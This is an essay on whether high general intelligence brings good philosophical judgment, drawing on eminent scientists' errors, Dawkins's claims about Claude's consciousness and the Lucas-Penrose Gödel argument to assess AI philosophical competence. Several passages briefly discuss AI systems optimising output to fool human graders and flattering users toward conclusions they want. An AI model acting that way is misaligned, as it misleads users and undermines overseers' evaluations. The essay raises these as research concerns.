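# Does intelligence bring good philosophical judgment? Evidence from people and what it implies for AI

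## How evidence about people could bear on AI

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system with high general ability will also be good at philosophy. Some expect competence by default, meaning that AI systems will become good at philosophy as a by-product of general ability, without special training. Others doubt this, partly because very intelligent people often reason badly about philosophical questions, and professional philosophers who have read the same literature defend incompatible answers. If intelligence does not bring good philosophical judgment in people, they see no reason to count on it doing so in machines.

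An AI system that advises people, or acts for them, has to apply words such as "honest" and "harmful" to situations that nobody had in mind when learning those words. Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), takes manipulation as an example. Brainwashing is clearly manipulation, but it is less clear whether emotional rhetoric is. A system that can predict how a listener will react to every possible phrasing constantly has to judge which phrasings are manipulative, sometimes in cases too complicated for a human to decide. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic and writes here only for himself, therefore thinks it important that AI systems do philosophy in ways people would endorse.

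### Two abilities and a missing answer key

General intelligence is the ability that intelligence tests estimate. People who do well on one mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as mental arithmetic or shape puzzles. Psychologists infer general intelligence from this pattern because a single underlying ability would explain it. The scores measure how far a person is from the average, not how much ability they have in absolute terms. Test makers also know the right answers in advance. When people speak of an AI system's general ability, they usually mean, more loosely, that it performs well on a wide range of tasks.

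Philosophical judgment is skill at reaching well-supported, consistent views on questions that neither experiment nor proof settles. Examples include whether it is wrong to use pigs in medical experiments, and whether a person knows something if their belief is well grounded but true only by luck. Philosophers often approach such questions through case judgments, which are people's verdicts on described situations. Many authors call these intuitions. Philosophers propose a general principle, compare it with their verdicts on cases, and revise one or the other until the two fit, a state they call reflective equilibrium.

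Few of these questions have an agreed answer, which makes the skill hard to score. Carlsmith compares philosophy with other fields where evidence comes slowly. Nobody can grade a ten-year forecast today, but an evaluator can grade shorter-term forecasts, or older ones whose outcomes are known. Ethics has no comparable check. Ethicists sometimes converge, but they may not have converged on the truth. A more basic difficulty may be that philosophy lacks a working definition. *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, an essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, calls this the main obstacle both to expanding this kind of work and to automating it.

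Researchers who want to study philosophical judgment therefore need substitutes for the answer key. One is stability, which an experimenter can test by presenting the same cases in a different order or wording the same facts differently. A change in judgment caused by order alone is an order effect, and one caused by wording alone is a framing effect. Someone who calls an act wrong under one wording and permissible under another has made at least one mistake, and the experimenter can tell this without knowing which verdict was mistaken. However, the test detects only inconsistency, so a dogmatist who gives the same wrong verdict every time passes it.

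A related check is whether a person's principles and verdicts are consistent, meaning they could all be true together. It has a similar weakness, since people who reason flawlessly from a false assumption are still consistent.

We can learn a little more from how much experts agree. Suppose a question has exactly one right answer and philosophers split 40, 35 and 25 per cent among three incompatible ones. Then at least 60 per cent of them are wrong, whichever answer is right. In general, the share who are wrong is at least one minus the share who hold the most popular answer. When everyone agrees, this minimum is zero, which is uninformative because a unanimous profession can still be mistaken. The calculation also assumes that a right answer exists, which Carlsmith doubts for parts of ethics.

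Demonstrable mistakes, such as an invalid step, a misquoted theorem or a false factual premise, are the firmest evidence. But they show only that an argument failed. Its conclusion may be true for other reasons, and most philosophical disputes do not depend on such mistakes.

One could also grade the quality of philosophical work, whatever answer it reaches. The philosopher Timothy Williamson has proposed standards for this. According to the abstract of a 2025 talk, *Must Do “Must Do Better” Better*, they say that good philosophy prefers precision to profundity, uses formal models with testable predictions where it can, and accepts constraints from other disciplines. The talk disputes part of Williamson's methodology, so the standards are themselves a matter of philosophical dispute.

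### The dispute over competence by default

Carlsmith divides the problem into capability, whether an AI system can do the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection, and disposition, whether it will do it. He expects capability "by default, eventually". The traditional argument, with which he broadly sympathizes, is that a system better than people across the board is also better at philosophy. That is nearly true by definition, so it doesn't help us predict the philosophical ability of a system that outperforms people in mathematics and programming but has not yet shown what it can do in ethics. Carlsmith grants that timing matters, since people will use earlier, less capable systems for safety work and may want them to have philosophical skill sooner than it would develop unaided.

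Carlsmith worries more about disposition. A superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more able than any person, could know precisely how people would extend their idea of manipulation to a strange new case, and not care. His target is "human-like" philosophy, and he suspects that some questions, above all in ethics, have no answer independent of human ways of reflecting. On that view, a system can become capable of such philosophy by learning very well how people reason, including how clever people reason badly.

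A more substantial argument for competence by default starts from evolution. In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog observes that natural selection never favoured people for having true philosophical beliefs. It favoured reproduction, which a general ability to reason helped with. Yet people now know some philosophical truths, including, in the blogger's view, that the external world is real and that logical positivism (roughly, the doctrine that a claim nobody could verify has no meaning) is false. Philosophical ability must therefore have been a by-product of general reasoning. AI developers will plausibly aim at clear thinking about important subjects more directly than evolution did, so Bentham's Bulldog concludes that their systems should in the limit surpass people at philosophy.

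The argument assumes that people have philosophical knowledge, so it will not persuade a reader who thinks philosophers have only opinions. Even with that assumption, it shows only that general reasoning can produce some philosophical competence, not how much more competence comes with more reasoning power. The same history can also be read more pessimistically, because if evolution never rewarded right answers to abstract questions, it also had no way to weed out wrong ones.

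Bentham's Bulldog "could see things going either way" on whether general superintelligence would bring exceptional philosophical ability. One reason for doubt is that reflection might only make beliefs more coherent, so a thinker with bad starting points would end up consistent and wrong. The essay's estimate of about 60 per cent is for a different question, whether people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. The author's impression is that existing models' philosophical answers are better than those of most undergraduates and somewhat worse than those of doctoral students.

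Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, is the most persistent of the doubters and has written about the nature of philosophy for more than a decade. Forethought interviewed him in June 2026 on topics including whether the philosophical competence of leading AI systems must lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. Dai holds that people do a lot of bad philosophy and often cannot recognise good philosophy. One of his examples is the popularity among professional philosophers of a particular answer to a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. In comments on an online forum, he adds that the vast majority of people seem to lack two things they would need to reflect well on their values: raw cognitive capacity and a reasonable philosophical tradition. He therefore thinks intelligence matters but is not enough.

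Dai separately argues that training AI requires either massive amounts of data or fast and cheap feedback, and that philosophy has neither. He therefore expects AI to accelerate mathematics, programming and the manipulation of people more than it accelerates philosophy. He thinks it might even slow philosophy down, if systems become better at inventing plausible arguments than at making real progress. In the same comments, he concedes that AI could conceivably speed philosophy up more than science, because scientists have to wait for experimental results and philosophers seemingly do not. Bentham's Bulldog emphasizes this point.

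Dai also commented directly on Carlsmith's essay, and listed five difficulties:

- Feedback from human examples and human graders is slow and expensive and has no trustworthy ground beneath it, so AI systems might surpass people in most areas while remaining worse or distorted in philosophy. By then it could be too late to stop.
- Human evaluations do not look safe once a superhuman system is optimising its output to score well on them.
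- Methods for letting people supervise systems more able than themselves have so far been underwhelming, and they face special trouble in philosophy.
- A system might look philosophically competent and still have missed important parts of what human philosophers do.
- Much of human philosophy has to be wrong, given how far people disagree. Developers must choose between imposing one tradition on everybody and reproducing the whole spread of traditions, and Dai finds neither acceptable.

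He thinks these are closely related, and that many of them stem from the lack of a good explicit account of what philosophy is or should be.

Much of this depends on whether people can recognise good philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog thinks they recognise it better than they produce it. For example, it is easier to see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit is doing excellent work than to write at his level. Bentham's Bulldog bases a training plan on this premise, in which human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, the improved systems grade the next generation, and so on. A reader commenting on the essay at Forethought asked why anyone should believe the premise. If Dai is right that people often miss good philosophy, the human graders will reward whatever resembles it. Evidence about human judgment is relevant to this plan even if AI minds are not like human ones,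 because people would write the examples and do the first round of grading.

Another plan in the same essay, which Bentham's Bulldog credits to Carl Shulman, doesn't rely on graders. Developers would build several systems with different rules for forming beliefs, see which does best on questions with checkable answers, and trust that one on the rest. The plan assumes that skill on checkable questions carries over to uncheckable ones. Intelligence tests consist of checkable questions, so studying whether high scorers also show good philosophical judgment is a way to examine that assumption in people.

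Williamson would expect skill in the sciences to carry over to philosophy. According to the post *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (April 2026), he sees philosophy as a science, though not a natural one, that differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other. Its methods overlap with theirs, and it advances through the small contributions of thousands of researchers, some great and some mediocre, rather than through a few visionaries. On this view, if AI systems can automate the sciences, they should be able to automate philosophy too, and many copies could work on its subproblems in parallel.

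Dai answers that science and mathematics have at least imperfect formal models, while philosophy has nothing remotely like them. Mathematics has logic and set theory, and science has Solomonoff induction, an idealised procedure that considers every computable hypothesis, favours simpler ones, and updates on the data. If philosophy were just another science, someone would have to explain why its methods are so much less well understood. The post's author, who wanted Williamson's position to get a hearing, thinks Dai is more likely to be correct but is not confident. The lack of a formal model is arguably weaker evidence than Dai supposes, since scientists made a great deal of progress before anyone had formalised induction.

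A commenter on Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) offered a different diagnosis, arguing that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. The commenter concluded that anyone who wants to do good philosophy should build things, test ideas in practice, and fail often. Dai asked for examples of people who had gained philosophical clarity that way, and the reply described becoming less confused through founding a company, which is thin support. If the diagnosis is right, though, clever people go wrong in philosophy because nothing corrects them, not because they need to be cleverer.

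### From people to AI in four premises

The inference from people to AI needs roughly the following steps:

1. People of very high general intelligence reason badly about philosophical questions, and they do so often enough that the failures are not freak cases.
2. They fail because general intelligence does not supply philosophical judgment, and not because of something peculiar to their lives or their motives.
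3. The general ability of AI systems is like general intelligence in people in this respect.
4. The pattern continues at levels of ability that no person has reached.

These premises imply that high general ability will not by itself make an AI system good at philosophy. Even if they have only a fair chance of being true, developers should not rely on philosophical competence arising by default. The optimists also reason from people to AI. Their by-product argument infers what general reasoning will do for machines from what it did for humans, so anyone who rejects the third premise because AI systems are too unlike people must give up that argument as well as Dai's.

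The first premise is easy to overrate, because intelligence could improve philosophical judgment even if some brilliant people hold foolish opinions. Suppose, for illustration, that general intelligence and philosophical judgment had a correlation of 0.3, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one, and that both followed a bell-shaped distribution. People three standard deviations (a unit of typical distance from the average) above average in intelligence would then be, on average, 0.9 standard deviations above average in judgment, with a spread around that figure of √(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.95. About one in six of them would still have worse philosophical judgment than the average person. With a correlation of 0.6, it would be about one in eighty, and a few striking anecdotes can't distinguish between these two cases.

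Any human case that someone brings into the dispute therefore has to face four questions, one for each premise.

*Was it clearly an error?* Being unpopular doesn't make an opinion mistaken, and without an answer key a critic may only be reporting a disagreement. A case counts for more when one of the substitutes for an answer key has revealed an error, e.g., when someone has pointed to the invalid step or shown that the verdict changes with the wording.

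*Was the bad reasoning caused by a limit of ability or by something else?* A person may reason badly because the problem is too hard, but also because they want a certain conclusion, are overconfident after success elsewhere, or work where nobody corrects them. Dai describes morality as largely a status game, and if he is right, some bad moral reasoning is competent reasoning toward another goal.

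*Would that cause be present in an AI system?* An AI system may have nothing like an ageing celebrity's vanity. The lack of correction clearly does carry over, because the shortage of feedback that lets human errors stand also deprives developers of a training signal. AI systems may also have causes of error of their own. In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, Dai argues that a careful thinker today should be uncertain about the nature of values, whereas developers train AI systems to be sure that serving human intentions is right. Such training could suppress or distort philosophical reasoning in an otherwise capable system. A commenter replied that developers might have one system do philosophical research and others act on people's instructions, but was unsure whether this would remove the conflict.

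Studies of people cover only the human range of ability, so they can't show whether the relation between intelligence and philosophical judgment holds above that range. If the illustrative correlation of 0.3 held without limit, a system ten standard deviations above the human average in general intelligence would be three above it in philosophical judgment, better than nearly everyone alive. But the relation could flatten out, or it could steepen once a reasoner can follow every branch of an argument too complex for people to hold in memory. Observing such a system directly might not settle the question either, because people would be judging philosophy beyond their own competence. Researchers on a Forethought podcast have discussed whether people could tell that an AI system had become superhuman at philosophy.

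## Eminent scientists who went wrong outside their field

People who doubt that intelligence brings good judgment often point to Nobel laureates. Winning a science prize takes exceptional ability, yet some winners have gone on to defend astrology, telepathy or homeopathy. Critics call this the Nobel disease. In *The Nobel Disease*, Basterfield, Lilienfeld and colleagues (2020) describe eight cases. They counted a belief only if it was highly implausible given scientific knowledge, rejected by essentially all experts, and based mostly on anecdote. The laureate also had to hold it with conviction, so wondering whether telepathy exists did not count.

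| Laureate | Prize | What he came to claim |
|---|---|---|
| Linus Pauling | Chemistry 1954, the chemical bond | Very large doses of vitamin C prevent colds, treat schizophrenia and prolong the lives of cancer patients |
| William Shockley | Physics 1956, the transistor | IQ differences between Black and white Americans are largely or entirely genetic, and the state should pay "genetically disadvantaged" people to be sterilised |
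| James Watson | Medicine 1962, the structure of DNA | Black people are inherently less intelligent than white people, and sunlight increases sexual urges |
| Brian Josephson | Physics 1973, currents through superconducting junctions | Water can "remember" substances dissolved in it; telepathy and cold fusion deserve serious support |
| Nikolaas Tinbergen | Medicine 1973, animal behaviour | Parents can cure autism by holding their children for long periods |
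| Kary Mullis | Chemistry 1993, a method of copying DNA | HIV does not cause AIDS, and astrology is sound |
| Louis Ignarro | Medicine 1998, nitric oxide in the body | A supplement works in people because its ingredients helped mice |
| Luc Montagnier | Medicine 2008, the discovery of HIV | Highly diluted DNA emits electromagnetic waves, and vaccines cause autism |

Pauling's case shows most clearly how such an error develops. *Nobelists Gone Wild*, a book chapter by Lilienfeld, Basterfield and colleagues (2021), traces it to a kidney disease that he brought under control in the 1940s with a special diet and vitamin supplements. He credited the supplements. In the 1970s he and Ewan Cameron gave 100 patients with advanced cancer 10,000 milligrams of vitamin C a day, compared them with 1,000 untreated patients from the same hospital, and reported that the treated patients lived three to four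 times longer. They had not matched the groups for age, stage of cancer or general condition, so the treated patients may have been less ill. The Mayo Clinic then ran three double-blind trials, in which neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting the vitamin, and found no benefit. Pauling dismissed the trials and went on promoting the treatment.

Pauling was wrong about cancer, for reasons that are easy to see. He was less wrong about colds. The science writer Sam Kean (2025), in a podcast episode also called *The Nobel Disease*, reports that the vitamin may shorten a cold but does not prevent one. It is harder to say what Pauling's case implies for philosophy. He made his mistake in a field that had a good test and refused to accept the result, which is a bad sign for fields that have no test at all. But designing a clinical trial is a particular skill that chemists don't learn, and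 lacking it is weak evidence about how well someone would reason about ethics. Most of the cases in the table are like this. Shockley's comes closest to philosophy, since a proposal to pay people to be sterilised is a moral judgment as well as a claim about genes, but the three criteria measure only the scientific part.

### Suggested causes

Intelligence tests measure how well people think when they try their hardest, while tests of cognitive bias mostly measure how they usually think. Basterfield and colleagues suggest that brilliant people can examine an idea better than others but often don't bother, especially when they are sure they are right. The psychologist Robert Sternberg adds that clever people are tempted to believe that they know nearly everything and that they are immune to error. This sounds plausible, but Lilienfeld and colleagues admit that applying it to laureates is conjecture,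 because they know of no systematic evidence that laureates are more narcissistic than other people.

They also think cleverness can make matters worse by making people better at defending what they already want to believe. Kean's example is Benjamin Franklin, a vegetarian on principle until he smelled fish frying. Franklin then remembered seeing smaller fish in the stomach of such a fish, concluded that he was entitled to eat it, and remarked how convenient it is to be a reasonable creature.

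Another cause is the loss of critical colleagues, which shows in how Ignarro and Montagnier published their work. Ignarro published his mouse study in the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, which let him submit it without peer review because he was a member. He did not disclose that he was working for the company that sold the supplement. By 2012 the company had paid him at least 15 million dollars. Montagnier published his paper on DNA waves in a journal that he had founded and edited, which accepted it two days after he submitted it. Flattery from outside science probably contributes too. According to the Wikipedia article *Nobel disease*, the laureate Paul Nurse noticed that after his prize, journalists took him seriously on subjects he knew little about.

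Laureates have also often succeeded by defying a consensus. Kean points out that some prize-winning ideas seemed mad when first proposed, so these scientists needed great tenacity and perhaps a liking for going it alone. After being right once when most of their peers were wrong, they may find it hard to notice when the consensus is correct. Mullis compared acceptance of the HIV theory to the excommunication of Galileo.

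The Nobel Prize can't be the whole cause. Pauling was crediting vitamins with health benefits more than a decade before he won, and Josephson took up transcendental meditation in the late 1960s, several years before his award. Basterfield and colleagues also list Egas Moniz, who promoted lobotomy for mental illness. He won the prize for that work, so the Nobel committee made the same mistake.

### Two physicists on philosophical questions

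Lilienfeld and colleagues mention Stephen Hawking only as an example of a brilliant scientist who never won a Nobel Prize. His best-known remark about philosophy is in *The Grand Design* (2010), written with the physicist Leonard Mlodinow. The book opens with questions such as what reality is and where everything came from. Hawking and Mlodinow write that these questions traditionally belonged to philosophy, but that philosophy is dead because philosophers have not kept up with science, particularly physics.

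They then defend a position they call model-dependent realism, on which it is pointless to ask whether a scientific model is true of reality itself, and one can ask only whether it agrees with observation. This position is itself philosophy, since no experiment could establish it, and philosophers of science have argued for decades over close relatives of it. A defender can reply that Hawking meant the academic profession, not the activity. That removes the contradiction, but the claim that the profession has not kept up with physics is still false, since many philosophers of physics have doctorates in physics and publish on it. The remark is therefore a mistake on either reading. Model-dependent realism is not clearly a mistake, because able philosophers still hold and dispute views like it.

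David Albert, a philosopher at Columbia University with a doctorate in theoretical physics, is one of the people Hawking overlooked. In 2012 he reviewed *A Universe from Nothing: Why There Is Something Rather than Nothing*, by the physicist Lawrence Krauss. Krauss starts from quantum field theory, in which empty space is unstable and particles can arise in it. He adds, more speculatively, that space itself may arise in a similar way where there was none, and that even the laws of physics may vary at random between universes.

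Albert objected that empty space, in this theory, is not nothing. It is one arrangement of the theory's fields, and a state with particles is another. Krauss had therefore explained how one arrangement turns into another, as a hand can close into a fist, but not why there are any fields or why they obey these laws. The further steps have the same gap, because whatever produces space or selects laws must already be something.

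Krauss replied that philosophers keep changing what they mean by "nothing", and that he cared about the nothing that physics can investigate. He also said in an interview that he had not claimed a definitive demonstration, only that physics had found plausible mechanisms. This is a reasonable defence of the physics, but it gives up the claim in the book's subtitle, because people who ask why there is something rather than nothing are also asking why there are fields and laws. The argument contains a demonstrable error, since "nothing" changes its meaning between the premises and the conclusion. Whether the original question has an answer, or even makes sense, remains open, and Krauss might be right that physicists can say as much about it as anyone ever will.

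### Dawkins and the chatbot

In May 2026, the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins took up the disputed question of whether AI systems are conscious. *When Dawkins met Claude* (Dawkins, 2026), published in the online magazine UnHerd, describes his long conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI system, which wrote him sonnets in several styles within seconds. He began with Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a judge exchanges messages with a hidden machine and tries to tell whether it is human. Dawkins treated the game as a test of consciousness, and held that the longer and more searching the conversation, the more convinced we should be that an entity that passes is conscious. He asked what more it could take to convince anyone, and told Claude, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!"

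Dawkins's second argument came from his own field, evolutionary biology. Natural selection gave animals consciousness, but if Claude is competent without it, evolution could have produced "competent zombies", creatures that behave as we do and feel nothing. On the blog Why Evolution Is True (2026), the evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne quotes Dawkins's three possible explanations for why it didn't. Consciousness may be a useless by-product, like the whistle on a steam engine. Pain may have to be felt, because an animal could ignore a painless warning. Or there may be two ways of being competent, one conscious and one not.

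The third possibility undermines the inference to Claude, because if competence can arise in two ways, we can't tell from Claude's competence which way it arose. Even the second explains only why consciousness helped animals. A reply in Quillette (2026) argued similarly that consciousness serves survival and reproduction, and that a computation needs neither.

The fullest reply to the main argument came from Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who works on consciousness. Seth (2026) argues that people assume consciousness and intelligence go together because they know they are conscious and think themselves intelligent. Fluent language is especially likely to trigger this assumption. Few people think AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has feelings, although it works in much the same way as Claude. Seth also offers another explanation for the impressive sentences, which is that developers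 train language models on a large share of everything people have written, including a great deal about their inner lives. Finally, he argues that conscious AI is possible only if consciousness is a matter of computation alone, which he doubts.

The second point is the strongest objection, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a conscious Claude would talk as it did to Dawkins with probability 0.95, and a Claude without any experience, trained on the same text, would do so with probability 0.9. The conversation then multiplies the odds of consciousness by 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06, so someone who began at 50 per cent should end at about 51. The conversation can be strong evidence only if an unconscious system would be unlikely to produce it, and Claude's training makes that hard to believe.

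Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician, defends Dawkins in *On AI consciousness, the Turing test, solipsism and Richard Dawkins' new essay*. He grants that Turing's paper is usually read as being about intelligence, so the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had a point when he accused Dawkins of conflating intelligence with consciousness. But Turing also observed that we know other people only from outside, and by "polite convention" assume that everyone thinks. Dawkins extended the convention to Claude. The usual objection is that other people have brains like ours and Claude doesn't. Häggström replies that this assumes we know which resemblances matter, when nobody does.

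Häggström is right that confident denial of AI consciousness is no better founded than confident belief, but his argument supports only uncertainty, a weaker position than the one Dawkins expressed to Claude. Disagreement among specialists doesn't justify inferring consciousness from conversation either. *Two replies to Dawkins on AI consciousness*, a set of course slides from Sorbonne Université, points out that two rival camps both reject that inference. Some philosophers hold that a state is conscious only if the mind also represents that state to itself, while Ned Block holds that experience can go beyond anything a creature is able to report. Both camps want a theory of the mechanism behind the behaviour.

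Whether Claude is conscious therefore remains disputed. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, reports in *AI and Consciousness* that a quarter of 582 AI researchers surveyed in 2024 expected conscious AI within ten years, and 60 per cent by 2100. He thinks we will not know in time. Critics have shown only that Dawkins's main evidence was weak.

In a second essay three days later, Dawkins (2026) published letters that two copies of Claude had written to each other at his suggestion, and wrote that he knew such systems flatter their users. To test this, he had asked one fresh copy whether Donald Trump was the worst American president and another whether he was the best, and neither would take a side. This was a sensible test of political flattery, but it did not address whether Claude's talk about its inner life came from human writing. An automatic reminder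 about judgment drifting in long conversations also appeared among the letters, and Dawkins wrote that he was not sure what it was about.

Seth notes the irony that Dawkins had taught a generation of readers to distrust arguments from personal incredulity, especially the argument that evolution must be false because one cannot imagine it. The NESS's *Richard Dawkins Discovers AI and Philosophy* (2026) attributes Dawkins's mistakes to writing outside his expertise, apparently without engaging adequately with a specialist. Much the same could be said of Hawking and Krauss. All three made errors that a specialist could quickly point out, which suggests that they lacked knowledge or criticism more than intelligence.

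### Why the lists give no rate

The article and the chapter together name 21 of the more than 600 science laureates, or about 3.5 per cent. This figure means little because nobody examined the other laureates. Nobody has applied the same criteria to a similar number of less famous scientists either. Basterfield and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are easy to cherry-pick and that there are probably no rigorous data on whether laureates err more than other scientists.

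Lists of eminent scientists who went wrong refute the claim that great ability guarantees good judgment, but they can't show that the two are unrelated. The illustration in the previous section shows why. Suppose 600 laureates are all three standard deviations above average in general intelligence. If intelligence and judgment were unrelated, about 300 of them would have worse judgment than the average person. With a correlation of 0.3, about 100 would, and with a correlation of 0.6, seven or eight. Someone looking for eight striking failures could probably find them in all three cases. Lilienfeld and colleagues base their conclusion that intelligence and rationality are largely independent on separate studies that correlate test scores with biases.

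The criteria also exclude laureates who defied the experts and turned out to be right, because the experts then changed their minds. And nobody compiles lists of scientists who reasoned well outside their field. Such a list could include Pauling himself, who campaigned against nuclear weapons testing and won a second Nobel Prize, for peace. It could also include Turing, a mathematician who published his imitation game in a philosophy journal. His paper discussed the problem that Dawkins got wrong, that behaviour might not reveal whether a machine feels itself thinking.

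A proper test would compare the beliefs of laureates with those of similar scientists who did not win. The closest studies compare publications instead. *Resting on Their Laureates?* (Bhattacharya, Bollyky and colleagues, 2023) matched 140 winners of the Nobel Prize in medicine with winners of the Lasker Award, a slightly less famous prize, who worked in the same field and were born within a decade of them. In the ten years before the prize, the future laureates published about one paper a year more than the Lasker winners and used newer ideas. Ten years after the prize, they published about one paper a year fewer and used older ideas. The paper also summarises work by the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran, who found that winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics were more likely than unsuccessful contenders to move outside the area that had made their name.

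In *Scientific elite revisited*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2020) followed 545 laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine and also found that they tended to change topics. After the prize, 14.2 per cent took up a new topic, against 1.8 per cent when the researchers shuffled the topics of their papers at random. This fits the astronomer Martin Rees's remark, reported by Hansson (2020), that ageing scientists too often venture into fields they have not mastered. But these moves did not usually end badly. The impact of the laureates' papers fell by 11 per cent in the year after the prize and recovered by the fourth year, and their output did not fall significantly. (Bhattacharya and colleagues did find a sharp fall in output, compared with both the laureates' own earlier output and that of Lasker winners, but they studied only medicine.) Most of the moves were to neighbouring topics with journals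 and referees, a much smaller step than from chemistry to philosophy.

### Which causes an AI system could share

Some of the suggested causes don't apply to an AI system, which does not age into a new career or collect honours. Its developers can also make it check everyday claims as carefully as exam answers. It usually wouldn't share the ignorance that hurt Hawking, Krauss and Dawkins, because language models train on the specialist literature. When Dawkins asked Claude what it was like to be Claude, it mentioned Thomas Nagel, the philosopher who made that form of question famous, and replied that it did not know whether it had an inner life. That answer was more careful than Dawkins's own verdict, although developers can train a system to sound careful.

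Other causes could carry over to AI systems. Even a system with no wishes of its own can reason toward a conclusion the user wants, and training on human approval may reward it for finding arguments for that conclusion. Developers who reward surprising discoveries could also encourage a habit of defying consensus. That habit would do little harm in mathematics, where a proof either works or doesn't, but more in ethics.

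The loss of critics is a greater worry. Users may come to treat a system that is nearly always right about science the way admirers treat laureates, and accept its philosophical opinions without examining them. The philosopher Dan Williams, in *Conspicuous Cognition Podcast*, expects that reactions like Dawkins's might become much more common as systems improve. If so, that also weakens the plan, described earlier, to have people grade AI philosophy and reward what is good, because Dawkins judges arguments far better than most people and fluent sentences still swayed him considerably.

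Lilienfeld and colleagues favour the explanation that critical thinking is partly specific to a field and grows with practice there. They cite Donald Glaser, who won the physics prize for inventing the bubble chamber but never had comparable success in psychology. An AI system that practises mostly on problems with checkable answers could likewise reason well about those problems and worse about others. This bears directly on Carl Shulman's proposal to find the system that does best on questions with known answers and trust it on the rest. Nobel committees have chosen people on roughly that basis since 1901. Pauling was one of their choices, but nobody has measured how good the judgment of several hundred other laureates was outside their fields.

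## Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on black holes. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he argued that mathematical understanding cannot be computation, so no computer program could fully reproduce a human mathematician. He concluded that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate, governed by laws that physicists have yet to discover.

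Penrose was better prepared for his subject than Pauling was for cancer trials. His argument starts from Gödel's theorem, a result in mathematical logic that he had known since he was a graduate student. Logicians have also found the step where the argument fails, which is rarely possible in philosophy.

### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of axioms, which are starting statements, and rules for deriving further statements from them, all specified so exactly that a computer could check any derivation. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms describe the whole numbers with addition and multiplication. A system proves a statement if some derivation in it ends with that statement. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if it proves only true statements.

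In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent formal system containing a modest amount of arithmetic can prove every truth of arithmetic. Adding axioms doesn't help, because the theorem applies to the enlarged system too. Wolchover (2026), in *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, takes this to mean that mathematics can never have a "theory of everything".

Gödel assigned a number to every statement and every derivation. Whether derivation number *y* ends with statement number *x* then becomes a question that a calculation can settle. This let him construct, for any such system F, a statement G(F) that is equivalent to "F does not prove G(F)". Logicians call it the Gödel sentence of F. The rest is short:

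1. Suppose F proves G(F). Then some number encodes the derivation.
2. A calculation inside F can confirm that this number encodes a derivation of G(F). So F also proves "F proves G(F)", which amounts to the negation of G(F).
3. F therefore proves a statement and its negation, and is inconsistent.
4. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G(F). Since G(F) is equivalent to exactly that, G(F) is true.

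These steps are elementary enough to carry out within F. The logician Solomon Feferman points out that even Peano arithmetic proves "if F is consistent, then G(F)" (Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*). If F also proved "F is consistent", it would prove G(F), which step 4 rules out for a consistent system. So no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

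### The missing premise

The philosopher John Lucas was among the first to turn the theorem against the idea that minds are machines. It "seems to me to prove that Mechanism is false", wrote Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*. Penrose revived the argument in 1989, and its core is the same in both versions:

1. Suppose a formal system F captures everything that a human mathematician can establish.
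2. If F is consistent, F does not prove G(F).
3. The mathematician sees that G(F) is true.
4. So the mathematician can establish something that F does not prove, which contradicts the supposition.

The same reasoning applies to every formal system F. Formal systems can prove exactly what programs can list, so no program would match the mathematician either.

The problem is in step 3. Gödel's reasoning establishes that G(F) is true *if F is consistent*, but F can prove that conditional too. To outdo F, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. This seems easy for Peano arithmetic, but F is supposed to capture everything a mathematician could ever establish, and it might be as complicated as a brain. The philosopher David Chalmers sees no reason to believe that people could tell whether such a system is consistent. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, argues that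 if our reasoning were a sound formal system, we should expect to be able to prove the conditional but not our own consistency. As far as anyone can tell, that is our situation, so it can't be evidence that we are not machines.

The philosopher and logician Peter Koellner, in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018), uses an example to show how hard it can be to know that a system is consistent. He adds the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a certain search never finds a counterexample. If the hypothesis is false, the search eventually finds one, and Peano arithmetic proves that it has, which contradicts the new axiom. The enlarged system is therefore consistent exactly if the hypothesis is true, and nobody knew whether it was when Koellner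 wrote. One could reply that an idealised mathematician with unlimited time would find out. But to assume that such a person can settle the consistency of *every* system is to assume an ability that no computer has, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* collects Lucas's answers to some of these objections. He granted that people contradict themselves, but said they do so by mistake and drop the contradictions when they notice them. An inconsistent system proves every statement, while people don't believe just anything, such as that they live on Mars. This makes it likely that we are not hopelessly inconsistent, but the Lucas-Penrose argument needs certainty that we are consistent. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf objected in 1967 that our own system might be too complicated for us to write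 down its Gödel sentence. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help, but even with their help he would still have to know that the system is consistent.

C. H. Whiteley objected to Lucas's argument in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. Everyone else can see that it is true, but nobody concludes from this that other people have a mental power Lucas lacks.

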